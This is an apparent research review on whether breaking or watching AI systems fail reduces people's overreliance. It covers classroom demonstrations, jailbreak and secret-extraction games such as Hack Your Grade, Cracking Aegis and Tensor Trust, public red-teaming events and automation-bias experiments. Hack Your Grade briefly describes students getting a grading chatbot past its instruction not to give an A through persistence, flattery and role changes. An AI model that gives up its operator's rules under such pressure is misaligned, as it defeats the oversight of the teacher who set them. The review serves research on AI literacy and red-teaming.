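# Does Breaking AI Models Make People Trust Them Less Blindly?

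## What overtrust is and how a change in it can be measured

People overtrust an AI system when they expect more of it than its performance warrants. Chatbots built on large language models answer almost any question in the same fluent, assured tone, whether or not the answer is right. A user who believes a wrong answer may use it in a school essay, a court filing or a decision about her health. Some teachers, security trainers and event organisers now try to prevent this by showing people how AI systems fail, or by inviting them to cause failures themselves. They hope people will then check a chatbot's answers more carefully.

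A school district in Charleston, South Carolina, used the first method in the summer of 2026. *The trick to getting kids to stop trusting AI* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes how an instructor asked an AI tool for a map of the world in front of an auditorium of teachers and principals. The map labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth", showed "Africa" where Libya should be, and garbled dozens of other names. The audience gasped and laughed. The instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, runs AI for Education, an organisation that helps schools draft AI policies and train staff. She recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants children not to "over trust these tools".

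Brinnae Bent, who teaches AI and cybersecurity at Duke University, sets an assignment called Hack Your Grade, in which students try to get a high grade from a chatbot whose instructions forbid it to give an A. She presents the assignment in a video, OpenAI Academy's *Brinnae Bent* (2025), and in an interview for OpenAI's education newsletter. A student who asks for an A may get a 75, and after more pushing a 78. Some students raise their grade by persisting or by describing how hard they worked. Others ask the chatbot to play a different role, or to process a sum that adds up to a higher grade. The chatbot's final grade counts as the student's grade for the assignment.

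The Duke students have what can be called adversarial hands-on experience, because they themselves try to make an AI system fail, while the Charleston teachers only watched. Bent, who teaches the Duke students, says they found the exercise fun and told her it helped them think like a hacker and understand the limits of models. Neither she nor the Associated Press gives figures on whether people accepted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot afterwards.

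Breaking AI models might change what people do with AI outputs, or it might only entertain them. No published experiment seems to have let people attack a model and then measured, against a control group, how often they accept its wrong answers. The nearest evidence comes from other settings, including automated aids that fail during training, simulated phishing emails, and games based on inoculation theory, the idea that a weak dose of manipulation builds resistance to stronger ones. To interpret this evidence, we need to define what is being measured and what would count as a change in it.

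### Safeguard failures and factual errors

Hack Your Grade and the world map expose different faults. A chatbot that hands out a forbidden A has had a safeguard failure, meaning it has produced something its designers wanted it to refuse or keep secret. The map is a factual error, a wrong answer to an ordinary request. Most games in which people attack AI models are about safeguard failures, probably because a forbidden grade or a leaked password gives players a clear goal. Everyday overreliance involves factual errors, as when a pupil asks a normal question and copies an invented reference from the answer into her essay.

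Experience of safeguard failures can therefore help her only through transfer, which means applying what she learned to a different task, system or kind of failure. There is some reason to expect this. A student who has got a model to change a grade by flattering it has seen that a firm tone can have little basis, and she might remember this when a chatbot firmly tells her the date of a battle.

The case against looks at least as strong at first. An attacker is trying to make the model fail and can see from the grade on the screen when it has. In ordinary use, a chatbot can give a wrong date without anyone trying to cause an error, and the date looks exactly like a right one. Our student could reasonably conclude that chatbots go wrong when somebody tricks them and that, since she isn't tricking hers, its answers are fine. Practice in writing attacks also doesn't give her the subject knowledge,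 or the habit of looking things up, that would expose a false claim.

The map demonstration is more relevant to overtrust because it concerns factual errors. But a misspelled label like "Sopth" is easy to spot, and the errors that mislead people are plausible ones. A pupil might also learn only that AI tools are bad at labelling maps.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The usual way to test whether such a lesson worked is to ask people how much they trust AI before and after it, which measures an attitude. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), where XAI means explainable AI, uses Lee and See's definition of trust in automation as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's ..." under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behavior of acting on the system's output.

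People sometimes rely less on a system when they trust it less, but trust is only one of the things that affect reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, and a lesson about failures doesn't change those motives.

Several studies have found that people's trust in AI doesn't always match their reliance on it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface for researchers who question a chatbot about scientific papers. The interface splits each answer into separate claims, matches them with claims in the papers and lists relevant claims that the answer left out. Trust ratings fell by a small to moderate amount (0.44 standard deviations), but people's reliance on the chatbot did not change significantly. The interview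 study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found students who considered teaching staff far more credible than AI but still turned to AI because of social barriers to asking a person.

The most striking case is an experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* One group of students had four conversations with an assistant that argued for the wrong answer every time, and after each conversation the students saw the correct answer. They ended up rating this assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, against 4.1 for an assistant that had always been right. So the ratings did carry information. Even so, 61% adopted the bad assistant's answer in a fifth conversation, where the expected rate of switching by chance was around 40%. (The fifth question was one they felt unsure about, and the assistant's answer to it was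 sometimes right, so some of this was not foolish.)

Surveys of how often people check a chatbot's answers can't replace observing what they do. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, found practically no correlation between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (r = .01), though 67% said they double-check. Both figures rely on single-question self-reports. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used real conversations instead, classifying about 369,000 user replies to chatbot answers that contained something checkable. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. The 67% and 28.7% aren't strictly comparable, because chat logs miss whatever users look up elsewhere, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about what people say about their own checking.

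Trust ratings also change for reasons unrelated to the lesson being tested. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) studied an exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. Ratings fell from 5.13 to 4.70 among those who did the exercise, but they also fell from 4.91 to 4.54 in the control group, perhaps because both groups had heard about the limitations of AI. Without the control group, the exercise would have appeared to reduce overtrust.

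In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on human decisions with AI advice and concluded that researchers cannot tell from trust measurements whether people rely on AI appropriately. A fall in a trust score after a hacking workshop is therefore little more than a reason to measure behaviour.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

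Behaviour can go wrong in two directions. Overreliance is accepting outputs that are wrong, and underreliance is rejecting outputs that are right. (Research on automated aids calls following a wrong recommendation a commission error, and missing a problem because the aid did not report it an omission error.)

Suppose that after a workshop people accept fewer wrong answers. They may have become better at recognising them, or they may have become readier to say no to everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how observers tell signals from noise, keeps these apart, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. It starts from two numbers: H, the share of right answers that a person accepts, and F, the share of wrong answers that she accepts. Each is converted into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve below which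 that share of the curve lies. Then

- discrimination, d′ = z(H) − z(F), is how well she tells right answers from wrong ones; it is zero if she accepts both at the same rate;
- response bias, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], is her general leaning; it is negative if she tends to accept answers and positive if she tends to reject them, whatever their quality.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly divides the loss from mistakes into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the other from following it on the wrong occasions.

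Some people start out accepting too little of an AI's advice. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on matters from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they rejected wrong advice 80% of the time but adopted right advice only 34% of the time. Since the AI was right in 77% of all cases, this made them less accurate. In a small study of ChatGPT users, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants accepted too much, and ended up agreeing with 33 of 34 right answers and 9 of 13 wrong ones. The difference may be that the people in the pooled data had a judgement of their own to defend, while chatbot users often ask about things they don't know and get an answer with arguments to support it. A lesson that makes people more suspicious could therefore help chatbot users but harm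 people who already reject too much good advice.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that if a person's first answer already agrees with the AI's, her final answer can't be used to measure reliance. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer before they show the advice, and count how often people switch. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this method suits chatbots poorly, because a user may take half of an answer, or absorb its framing over several turns, without ever distinctly accepting or rejecting it. They propose, among other methods, a controlled study with planted errors. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes something similar for workplaces, and suggests that future tests could vary whether the AI's advice is better or worse than what staff would produce alone. Chat logs can't replace such tests, because although Biswas and Lin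 could count challenges, they had no record of which challenged answers were wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a user gets 100 answers, 50 of them wrong. She accepts 80% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones. When she rejects an answer, she uses her own, which is right half the time.

Of the 50 right answers, she accepts 40 and rejects 10, and she replaces 5 of those 10 with a correct answer of her own. Of the 50 wrong answers, she accepts 26 and rejects 24, and she replaces 12 of those 24 with a correct answer. She ends with 40 + 5 + 12 = 57 correct answers.

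If training cuts her acceptance of wrong answers to 32% and changes nothing else, she rejects 34 wrong answers instead of 24 and ends with 62 correct answers. If the training also cuts her acceptance of right answers to 60%, her total falls back to 57, the same as before the training.

Half the answers being wrong is a lot, however. If only 5 in 100 are wrong, the picture changes:

| | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | d′ | c | Correct, if 50 of 100 are wrong | Correct, if 5 of 100 are wrong |
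|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 52% | 0.79 | −0.45 | 57 | 87 |
| Better discrimination | 80% | 32% | 1.31 | −0.19 | 62 | 87 |
| General distrust | 60% | 32% | 0.72 | +0.11 | 57 | 78 |

With a fairly accurate model, better discrimination gives her about half a right answer more per hundred, and general distrust gives her nine fewer. A drop of little more than one percentage point in her acceptance of right answers would cancel the gain. She would do best by accepting everything, which would give her 95 right answers.

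The acceptance rates in the example are close to real ones. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian school students maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. The students accepted 52% of the wrong suggestions, and those in the control group accepted about 81% of the right ones. The assumption that half of the user's own answers are right matters just as much. It may be generous, because students in that study who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer in only 22 of 69 cases. But if our user looks things up when in doubt and gets nine out of ten answers right after rejecting a suggestion, general distrust lowers her score by only about one answer in a hundred when 5 suggestions are wrong (94 correct instead of 95), and raises it by eight when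 50 are wrong.

The example also treats all errors as equally bad, whereas somebody asking about drug doses might sensibly reject many right answers to avoid accepting one wrong one. It still shows that researchers have to report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. It also shows that making half the answers in an experiment wrong, which is convenient because it yields plenty of errors to count, will make general distrust look less harmful than it is with a mostly accurate chatbot.

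### What breaking a model might do

The hoped-for result is better discrimination, which means that people afterwards accept fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones as before. This can happen after some kinds of teaching. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), pupils who had taken a lesson on AI judged more accurately whether a chatbot's answers were correct.

An intervention could also cause general distrust, which a trust questionnaire could not distinguish from a reduction in overtrust. Puppart and Aru seem to have caused general distrust with a short text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. Students who read the text accepted only 63% of the right suggestions, while their acceptance of wrong ones did not fall significantly.

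The intervention may also change nothing. People may enjoy the afternoon, and even say that they trust AI less, but use it the next day as they always have. An intervention may also do harm. In their tally of attempts to improve appropriate reliance, Raees and Papangelis list seven positive effects, five negative effects and six cases with no explicit effect. Most of these attempts changed the AI's advice or its presentation rather than giving people lessons.

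The last possibility is misplaced confidence, where people come away believing they can now spot errors and so check less. A successful hack could encourage this, and so could a demonstration with errors so ridiculous that everyone spots them. The evidence is indirect. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which ChatGPT users overestimated their own performance, and those who knew more about AI overestimated it by more. This is a correlation, and it concerns knowledge of AI in general, so it doesn't show what an hour of attacking a chatbot would do. An experimenter could easily test that by asking participants how many of the wrong answers they think they caught and comparing that with the number they actually caught.

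## Workshops and games in which people break AI systems

Researchers have watched people attack AI systems, or look for their mistakes, in school workshops, online games and competitions. Six such studies observed 147 people in total. They address this report's question more directly than research on automated aids or phishing does, but none had a control group, and none asked people afterwards to judge a mix of right and wrong answers. The studies describe in some detail what people expect, notice and say while a model fails.

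### Children who catch a model's mistakes

Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, studied how 26 middle-school girls reacted to ChatGPT's mistakes. Adults involved in the programmes had concerns about live use, so the researchers showed the girls five screenshots of a question with ChatGPT's reply instead of letting them use the chatbot. For each screenshot, the girls wrote down whether they thought the reply was correct or incorrect, or that they were unsure. Three of the replies were wrong: a multiplication of two five-digit numbers, a list of research papers on machine learning, and an explanation of how to add a line break to a comment in Google Docs.

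The girls judged these three wrong replies to be correct 59% of the time. The Google Docs instructions misled the most girls (73%), partly because the reply set out numbered steps. Some girls trusted the list of papers because it gave dates and the titles seemed to fit.

This was an early version of ChatGPT, and a current model is unlikely to fail at multiplication, so the 59% can't be used to estimate how often chatbots mislead children now. The girls' reasons for believing the replies are more likely to still apply, since newer chatbots also lay out their answers neatly and show their working.

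At the start, the girls easily named benefits of ChatGPT but struggled to name drawbacks. After the researchers revealed the right answers, the girls named drawbacks quickly, and one asked why anyone should trust ChatGPT with medical questions if it couldn't multiply. Solyst and colleagues call this a shift from overtrust to disillusionment, meaning a more realistic view of what the system can do.

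It may have been that, but the girl generalized from one kind of error to every kind, and a system can be bad at sums and good at recalling medical facts, or the reverse. Soon afterwards, girls in the same workshop suggested "solving cancer" and therapy as future uses of AI, so either they weren't very disappointed or they expected the technology to improve. The researchers didn't give the girls a second set of replies to judge, so it is unclear whether they became better at telling right replies from wrong ones or only more willing to reject both.

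The girls had also discussed bias before they saw the five screenshots. The researchers had shown them ChatGPT's gift ideas for girls and for boys, and seven girls called the lists stereotyped. Most judgements of the wrong replies were still too trusting. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the discussion helped a little, but it clearly didn't make the girls wary of factual errors. This suggests that learning about one kind of failure may not make people more alert to another.

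Checking the answer did help. In one of the two workshop groups, some girls noticed something odd in ChatGPT's working and did the multiplication themselves, and others copied them. Only 5 of the 14 girls in that group (36%) accepted the wrong answer, compared with 8 of 12 (67%) in the other group, where hardly anyone checked. The numbers are small, but the checking spread before the researchers had told anyone that the answer was wrong.

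In *AI just keeps guessing*, Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave younger children a live model that failed. The 21 participants, aged 6 to 11, spent two 90-minute sessions on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which was made to test how well AI systems reason. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The children had to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. They could then press one button to have OpenAI's GPT-4o try the same puzzle and another to have it explain its answer. In the second session, they typed hints to help it.

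The children expected the model to succeed. One group that had just solved a puzzle easily assumed an AI would too, and a child added that AI "kind of knows everything". When the model got it wrong, they burst out laughing. Some children then compared the model's explanations with its grids. One girl found an explanation so unrelated to the grid that it was "like someone who is not listening". In another group, a boy thought the explanation was right and only the grid was wrong, but a girl noticed that two sentences in the explanation contradicted each other.

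The children saw for themselves that a sensible-sounding explanation can accompany a wrong answer, which is close to the problem of everyday overreliance. But they could spot errors much more easily than an ordinary chatbot user, because they had already solved the puzzle and a wrong grid is visible at a glance. Dangol and colleagues chose the puzzles for this reason, since people often need to know a subject to find mistakes in a text about it. This makes the lesson easy to follow, but it removes the difficulty of spotting errors that leads people to accept wrong answers.

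The exercise also needs a model that fails. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and a newer model might solve most of the same puzzles. Teachers who want to show failures will have to keep finding new ones, because pupils who see only old failures may conclude that the problem has gone away.

Some of the children drew sweeping conclusions. After the AI failed many times, one boy said that AI "is stupid" and only "gets lucky". That was a fair judgment of GPT-4o on these puzzles, but a child who applied it to every chatbot answer would reject many correct ones.

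### What people look for when they try to break a system

In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked 17 teenagers to "break" three systems: an image generator, Google's image search and the suggestions in Google's search bar. A system counted as broken if it produced something the teenager disagreed with or thought was incorrect or potentially harmful. The teenagers did this before and after a 15-minute lesson on bias in AI, and logged what they typed and what the systems produced.

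All of them managed it, but the lesson changed what they tried. The share of their inputs that concerned identity, such as race, gender or occupation, rose from 11.4% before the lesson to 48.4% afterwards, while the share that checked a fact fell from 16.7% to 4.7%. Among the faults they reported, harmful bias rose from 34.5% to 69.7% and misinformation fell from 40% to 22.7%.

Solyst and colleagues see this as evidence that the teenagers had become more aware of AI's social harms. The figures are less encouraging about overtrust, because the teenagers looked for what the lesson had just described and paid less attention to plain factual errors. If 15 minutes of teaching can change what people look for this much, what they learn from breaking a model probably depends heavily on what the organiser talks about first. An organiser who wants people to check ordinary answers would have to make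 those the target of the exercise.

The teenagers found factual errors mostly where they already knew the facts. One crocheted, and saw that the image generator had drawn a garment without recognisable stitches. Another knew a lot about sharks, and saw that it had drawn the wrong species. Each might well have missed the other's error. People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they usually can't catch its errors this way. The experience could still help if the crocheter concluded that the system makes as many mistakes about sharks as about stitches, but the researchers didn't test whether she would.

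These teenagers may already have known that AI can be wrong. Before the first round, one remarked that AI "will confidently say wrong answers as right ones". Fifteen of the 17 had some experience of computing, so they are a poor guide to teenagers in general. But if a pupil knows that AI can be wrong and still copies its answers without checking, hearing it again in a workshop won't change much.

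*Breakable Machine* (Hilke, Pope and colleagues, 2025) presents a classroom game for pupils aged 10 to 15. The pupils stand in front of a camera and try to get an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, to mislabel them with high confidence, for example as an astronaut. A screen at the front of the class shows the highest scores. Pupils can also call up a heat map showing which parts of the picture most influenced the label.

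One aim is for pupils to learn that a confident prediction can be wrong. That lesson would be valuable if it carried over to chatbots, but a chatbot usually conveys confidence through its tone, not through a score that pupils can watch rise and fall. Hilke and colleagues describe their paper as non-empirical and leave evaluating what pupils learn to future work.

### Adults who attack a chatbot

In *Cracking Aegis*, a game by Fu, Lu and colleagues (2025), the player has to get secrets out of Aegis, an AI character that guards an abandoned laboratory. GPT-4o generates the character's lines. The designers wanted to teach players about privacy. They had 22 people, most of them young and Chinese, play the game over a video call, and interviewed them after each scene and at the end.

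Many players said that the game reminded them of real scams or data leaks, and several said they would choose better passwords or be more careful with their data. They stated these intentions to the game's own designers right after playing. The game also included one small test of behaviour. Partway through, players received an urgent email with a suspicious link, and 14 of the 22 clicked on it, even though they had spent the previous scenes deceiving the character. At least two of them had recognised the email as suspicious but clicked because it was part of the game.

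The study had no comparison group, so we can't say whether more people would have clicked if they hadn't practised as attackers. But practising deception evidently didn't make most players cautious about a deception aimed at them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a comparison group and quantitative data, and suggest that players may need later reminders to turn their awareness into lasting habits.

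Beating Aegis is also weak evidence that AI systems in general are easy to fool. Early testers found the character too easy to persuade, so the designers made it more stubborn but kept it beatable. A win therefore mostly shows how hard the designers made the game. The same applies when a student beats a grading chatbot that her teacher set up to be beaten. The designers also advise against making the factual accuracy of a model's output central to such games, because models make things up. That advice is sensible for a game about privacy, but it leaves out fabrication, the fault that matters most when people rely on AI every day.

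Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured people's feelings and self-esteem before and after they attacked ordinary chatbots, but didn't measure trust or reliance. The 20 participants had studied at universities outside the Seoul area, whose graduates face prejudice in South Korea. For 45 minutes, each participant tried to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to produce prejudiced statements about people like them. They made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful. Distress and negative feelings both rose by a large amount (Cohen's d of about 1), and the participants' regard for their own group fell by a moderate amount. Positive feelings and individual self-esteem didn't change significantly.

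Their remarks about the chatbots' output are more relevant to overtrust. Several took the output as evidence of what other Koreans secretly think, even though they had written the prompts themselves and knew that their task was to provoke prejudice. One felt as if "the whole world is speaking to me", because the model had learned from society at large. Others found it hard to argue with statements that included statistics or had a logical structure, and briefly wondered whether the prejudice was accurate.

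If breaking a model taught people to doubt it, we would hardly expect participants to believe statements they had just pushed a chatbot into making. They ought to have discounted those statements, as they would a forced confession. It was partly reasonable to draw conclusions about society from the chatbot's output, since a model trained on human writing does pick up human prejudices. But the participants had no way to tell what came from society and what came from their own prompts.

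A safeguard failure may even make a model seem more truthful, because people could believe that the forbidden output reveals what it really knows and that its usual politeness was hiding it.

Like the teenagers, the participants did learn about the fault they were looking for, in this case bias, a risk that was new to most of them. Before the session they had known of AI's dangers only vaguely, typically from news stories about made-up answers, and they said the attacks had made the danger of bias concrete.

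*What Victims Take Away* (2026) uses records from Tensor Trust, a browser game, to examine what players do after being attacked. Each player protects a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model and tries to get into other players' accounts. The game shows players the text and outcome of every attack on their account. The researchers looked at whether players then changed their defence or reused the attack against somebody else. Observed behaviour is better evidence than an interview, but both responses are moves in the game, so a player who repairs her instructions hasn't shown that she would check a chatbot's answer about her tax return.

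The largest exercises have produced the least evidence about their participants. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three public red-teaming events, in which volunteers look for a model's faults. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, ran the first in autumn 2024 with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It enrolled 457 people, about three times as many as the six smaller studies combined. Participants tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a film and television guide to reveal spoilers, and a travel adviser to make factual errors or propose nonsensical trips.

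The travel task is unusual because it targeted factual errors, which makes it closer to everyday use than trying to extract a secret. The organisers could have asked participants to judge ordinary travel advice before and after the event, but Kennedy and colleagues report no such test and no survey of participants.

### Lower trust and more delegation

One study surveyed trust before and after people had seen an AI fail repeatedly, but they were using the AI rather than attacking it. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 41 people before and after a 24-hour hacking competition on a university campus. Competitors earned points by solving security puzzles and could ask an AI assistant for help. The researchers also analysed 2,299 chat messages.

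The competitors had overestimated how many challenges the AI could solve. After the event, their average estimate was 0.47 lower, and they reported less trust in its output. They blamed flawed reasoning, invented details and code that didn't work. Trust fell especially among people who knew the subject well, perhaps because they could see more of the mistakes. Still, 44% planned to use AI for security work.

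The competitors' behavior went in the opposite direction from their questionnaire answers. As the competition progressed, teams handed the assistant larger parts of the work, and many who had intended to work alongside it ended up giving it whole tasks. Less expert users often repeated a request in the hope of a better answer. Competitors came to rely on the assistant more even as they watched it make mistakes. This may have been reasonable, since they were short of time and the assistant was sometimes useful. But someone who saw only the questionnaires could have concluded that a day of AI failures had made the competitors more careful.

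The loss of trust may not have made competitors' view of AI more accurate. Tang and colleagues also gave the competition's challenges to AI agents, which plan their own steps and use software tools without human help. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place. The researchers concluded that poor prompts and missing context often held human teams back more than the model's reasoning did. The comparison is imperfect because the agents' tools and independence may also have helped them. Still, some competitors probably blamed the AI for failures that came from how they had used it.

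A single event may also be too short to teach people when to trust AI. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes how several cohorts of students changed over a course. Early on, they tended to accept AI outputs without question. Halfway through, after AI failures that had consequences for them, they were frustrated and began to doubt outputs they would have accepted before. By the end, they accepted suggestions in areas where they had verified that the AI was competent, and checked or overruled it when more was at stake.

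This would be the improvement in discrimination that teachers hope for. If the sequence is typical, a one-hour workshop might leave people in the frustrated middle stage. The girls who had seen ChatGPT fail at multiplication may have been at that stage when they went home. But these are informal teaching observations, and *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* itself says the proper test is a randomised trial with a later check on how people actually use AI.

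### What the studies measured

Only the hacking competition and the workshop with screenshots recorded anything close to how people rely on AI in everyday use, and neither did so after participants had finished seeing the failures.

| Study | Participants and task | Enjoyment | Awareness | Trust | Reliance | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solyst and colleagues, 2024 | 26 girls judge screenshots of ChatGPT | No | Group discussion | Group discussion | Acceptance of wrong replies, only before the girls learned the answers | None |
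| Dangol and colleagues | 21 children compare their solutions with GPT-4o's | Observed | Observed remarks | Expectations and remarks | No | None |
| Solyst and colleagues, 2025 | 17 teenagers try to break three systems | Observed | Kinds of fault they looked for | No | No | None |
| Hilke and colleagues | Game for pupils aged 10 to 15 | No | No | No | No | No evaluation yet |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 players extract secrets from an AI character | No | Interviews | No | No, only clicks on a link in the game | None |
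| Kim and colleagues | 20 adults provoke prejudiced output | Positive feelings, before and after | Interviews | No | No | None |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Public events, one with 457 people enrolled | No | No | No | No | None |
| Tang and colleagues | 41 competitors use an AI assistant | Ratings of the assistant | Survey | Survey, before and after | Chat logs, only during the event | None |

### Is it only entertainment?

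Nothing in the table disproves the criticism that breaking an AI system is only entertainment. But people's enjoyment isn't evidence for that criticism, because people can learn from lessons they enjoy.

Enjoyment helps to explain why people keep going. The children with the grid puzzles stayed interested as the puzzles got harder, and 14 of the 20 Koreans said that 45 minutes of attacking a chatbot was too short. Some of the fun comes from beating the machine. One of the children said, "We can go farther than the AI". A child who feels this way might trust her own reasoning more when a chatbot contradicts her, but she might also become overconfident about spotting its mistakes.

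Surprise is more informative, because people are surprised when their expectations turn out to be wrong. The children's laughter when the model failed a puzzle is decent evidence that they had overestimated it. It is much weaker evidence that they changed their expectations of the model, whether for puzzles or for other tasks.

People can also still be surprised by an AI's failures after they have come to expect them. Two of the children had watched GPT-4o fail at nine puzzles, and one of them predicted that it would get the tenth wrong. When it did, they were as amazed and amused as before. So an organiser can't tell from an audience's surprise what people will expect of the next answer.

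Breaking AI systems distressed some participants. The Koreans who provoked prejudice against their own group were sometimes amused at first, but the amusement faded as the output became more realistic. Five of them reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Neither amusement nor distress proves that anybody learned to check answers, but organisers should consider the risk of distress when they choose what to ask participants to provoke.

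Organisers of public events, by contrast, reply that training the participants was never their main aim. *Reality Check* (2025) describes public red teaming as a complement to expert testing, because members of the public may find failures that experts don't anticipate, for instance in other languages and cultures. Kennedy and colleagues also want to involve the public in the governance of AI, so that companies don't decide alone what counts as harm. One of their three events covered nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region, and the organisers say it provided data for new tests of AI models.

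Some participants value this too. The Korean participants felt that they were protecting their group by exposing the chatbots' prejudices, and Kim and colleagues report that they felt a greater sense of agency. The teenagers who audited image generators suggested sending their reports to the developers, though one doubted that companies would act on them because they "just want money".

This is a good defence of the events, but it doesn't show that they reduce overtrust. An event can uncover hundreds of faults while the people who found them learn nothing about their own use of AI. The two aims can also require different designs. The organisers of the first US event asked people to produce as many violations as possible, then picked the team for the second event from the 30 highest scorers. That makes sense for finding faults, but somebody who wanted to change habits would rather recruit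 people who seldom question a chatbot, and score them on how well they tell its wrong answers from its right ones.

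## Operators who saw an automated aid fail during training

In the 2000s, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology began running controlled experiments on whether people check an automated aid more carefully once they have seen it fail. Students operated a simulated spacecraft with the aid's help. The aid failed early on for some students and not for others, and the researchers recorded what everyone did when it failed later. These experiments have the control groups and measures of behaviour that the workshops lacked. However, the experimenters had programmed the aid to fail, and the students came across the failures while working rather than by attacking it.

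The aid was much simpler than a language model, but the problem persists with newer technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of checking for oneself, among people who use AI to make decisions, including medical diagnoses.

### The spacecraft task

The simulation, AutoCAMS, represents a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions within a target range. Occasionally a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a malfunctioning sensor. The aid then raises an alarm, identifies the fault and, in most versions, recommends what to do. A repair takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was right.

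The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent changes. Each reading is hidden until she clicks on it, and is hidden again after ten seconds. In the later version of the simulation, two to four readings were enough to confirm or disprove most diagnoses. But she also has to record a value every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, and checking takes time and attention away from these tasks. A pupil who could look up a chatbot's claim but has an essay to finish is in a similar position.

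In this task, an omission error means overlooking a fault because the aid raised no alarm, and a commission error means following a wrong diagnosis. Either error can result from complacency, which means monitoring or checking an automated system too little. The researchers measured complacency by comparing the readings each operator opened with those she needed, so they could see how carefully people checked even while the aid was right.

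In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) asked 56 engineering students to diagnose 18 faults. Of these students, 42 had an automated aid, which diagnosed all 18 faults correctly. The researchers had told them that the aid was imperfect and that they should check every diagnosis. The students with the aid got almost every fault right, compared with about 91% for those working alone. The aid then misdiagnosed a nineteenth fault, and 18 of the 42 students who had it (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified that fault correctly.

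Over all 19 faults, the students with an aid still did better, getting about 98% correct against 91% for those without one. So training for such an aid has to make people notice the rare wrong diagnosis without making them use the aid less, because they would then lose the benefit of its correct diagnoses.

### Hearing about failures and meeting them

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) compared students who met failures of an automated aid in training with students who only heard that failures were possible. The researchers recruited 24 engineering students and analysed the results of 23. After a four-hour session on finding faults by hand, the students practised with the aid on ten faults. For half of the students, the aid missed two faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. For the others, it caught all ten.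 Everyone heard the same warning that the aid could fail and should be cross-checked.

The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% (about 8 of 10) missed this fault too, compared with 18% (about 2 of 11) of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. With groups this small, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The students who had experienced missed alarms also checked more in the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when the aid was reporting no problem. They opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with about 14 for the others.

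When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the groups barely differed, with 22% and 18% missing it. The students who had seen the aid fail in training did as well as before, and the others had caught up. By then the others had experienced a missed alarm themselves, and they seem to have learned about as much from it as the first group had from the two in training.

This is further evidence that experience changes behaviour more than a warning does. But it also means that the training protected students against only one failure, since the untrained students had learned the same lesson after it in ordinary work. That may be reason enough to train pilots, for whom the first failure could be fatal. Where a first failure would do little harm, people could learn from it instead.

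However, people can only learn from failures they find out about. In the simulation, a missed fault eventually pushes the oxygen or another value out of range, and a wrong repair leaves the fault in place. A pupil may copy many invented references from a chatbot without ever discovering that they were invented, and so learn nothing from them. An exercise that makes errors visible could therefore help chatbot users more than it helped the Berlin students.

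### Experience with one function doesn't carry over to another

At the end of the same test, the aid raised an alarm but named the wrong fault. This time 74% of the students followed it, and those who had experienced missed alarms in training did no better than the others.

The comparison between the groups is weakened here because the aid had by now missed two faults for everyone. Two other results are more informative. During the first nine faults, before the aid had failed in the test, both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to checking its diagnoses. Training with missed alarms had therefore made students watch for missed faults but not check diagnoses more. Most students also still followed the false diagnosis at the end, although the aid had missed at least two faults for each of them.

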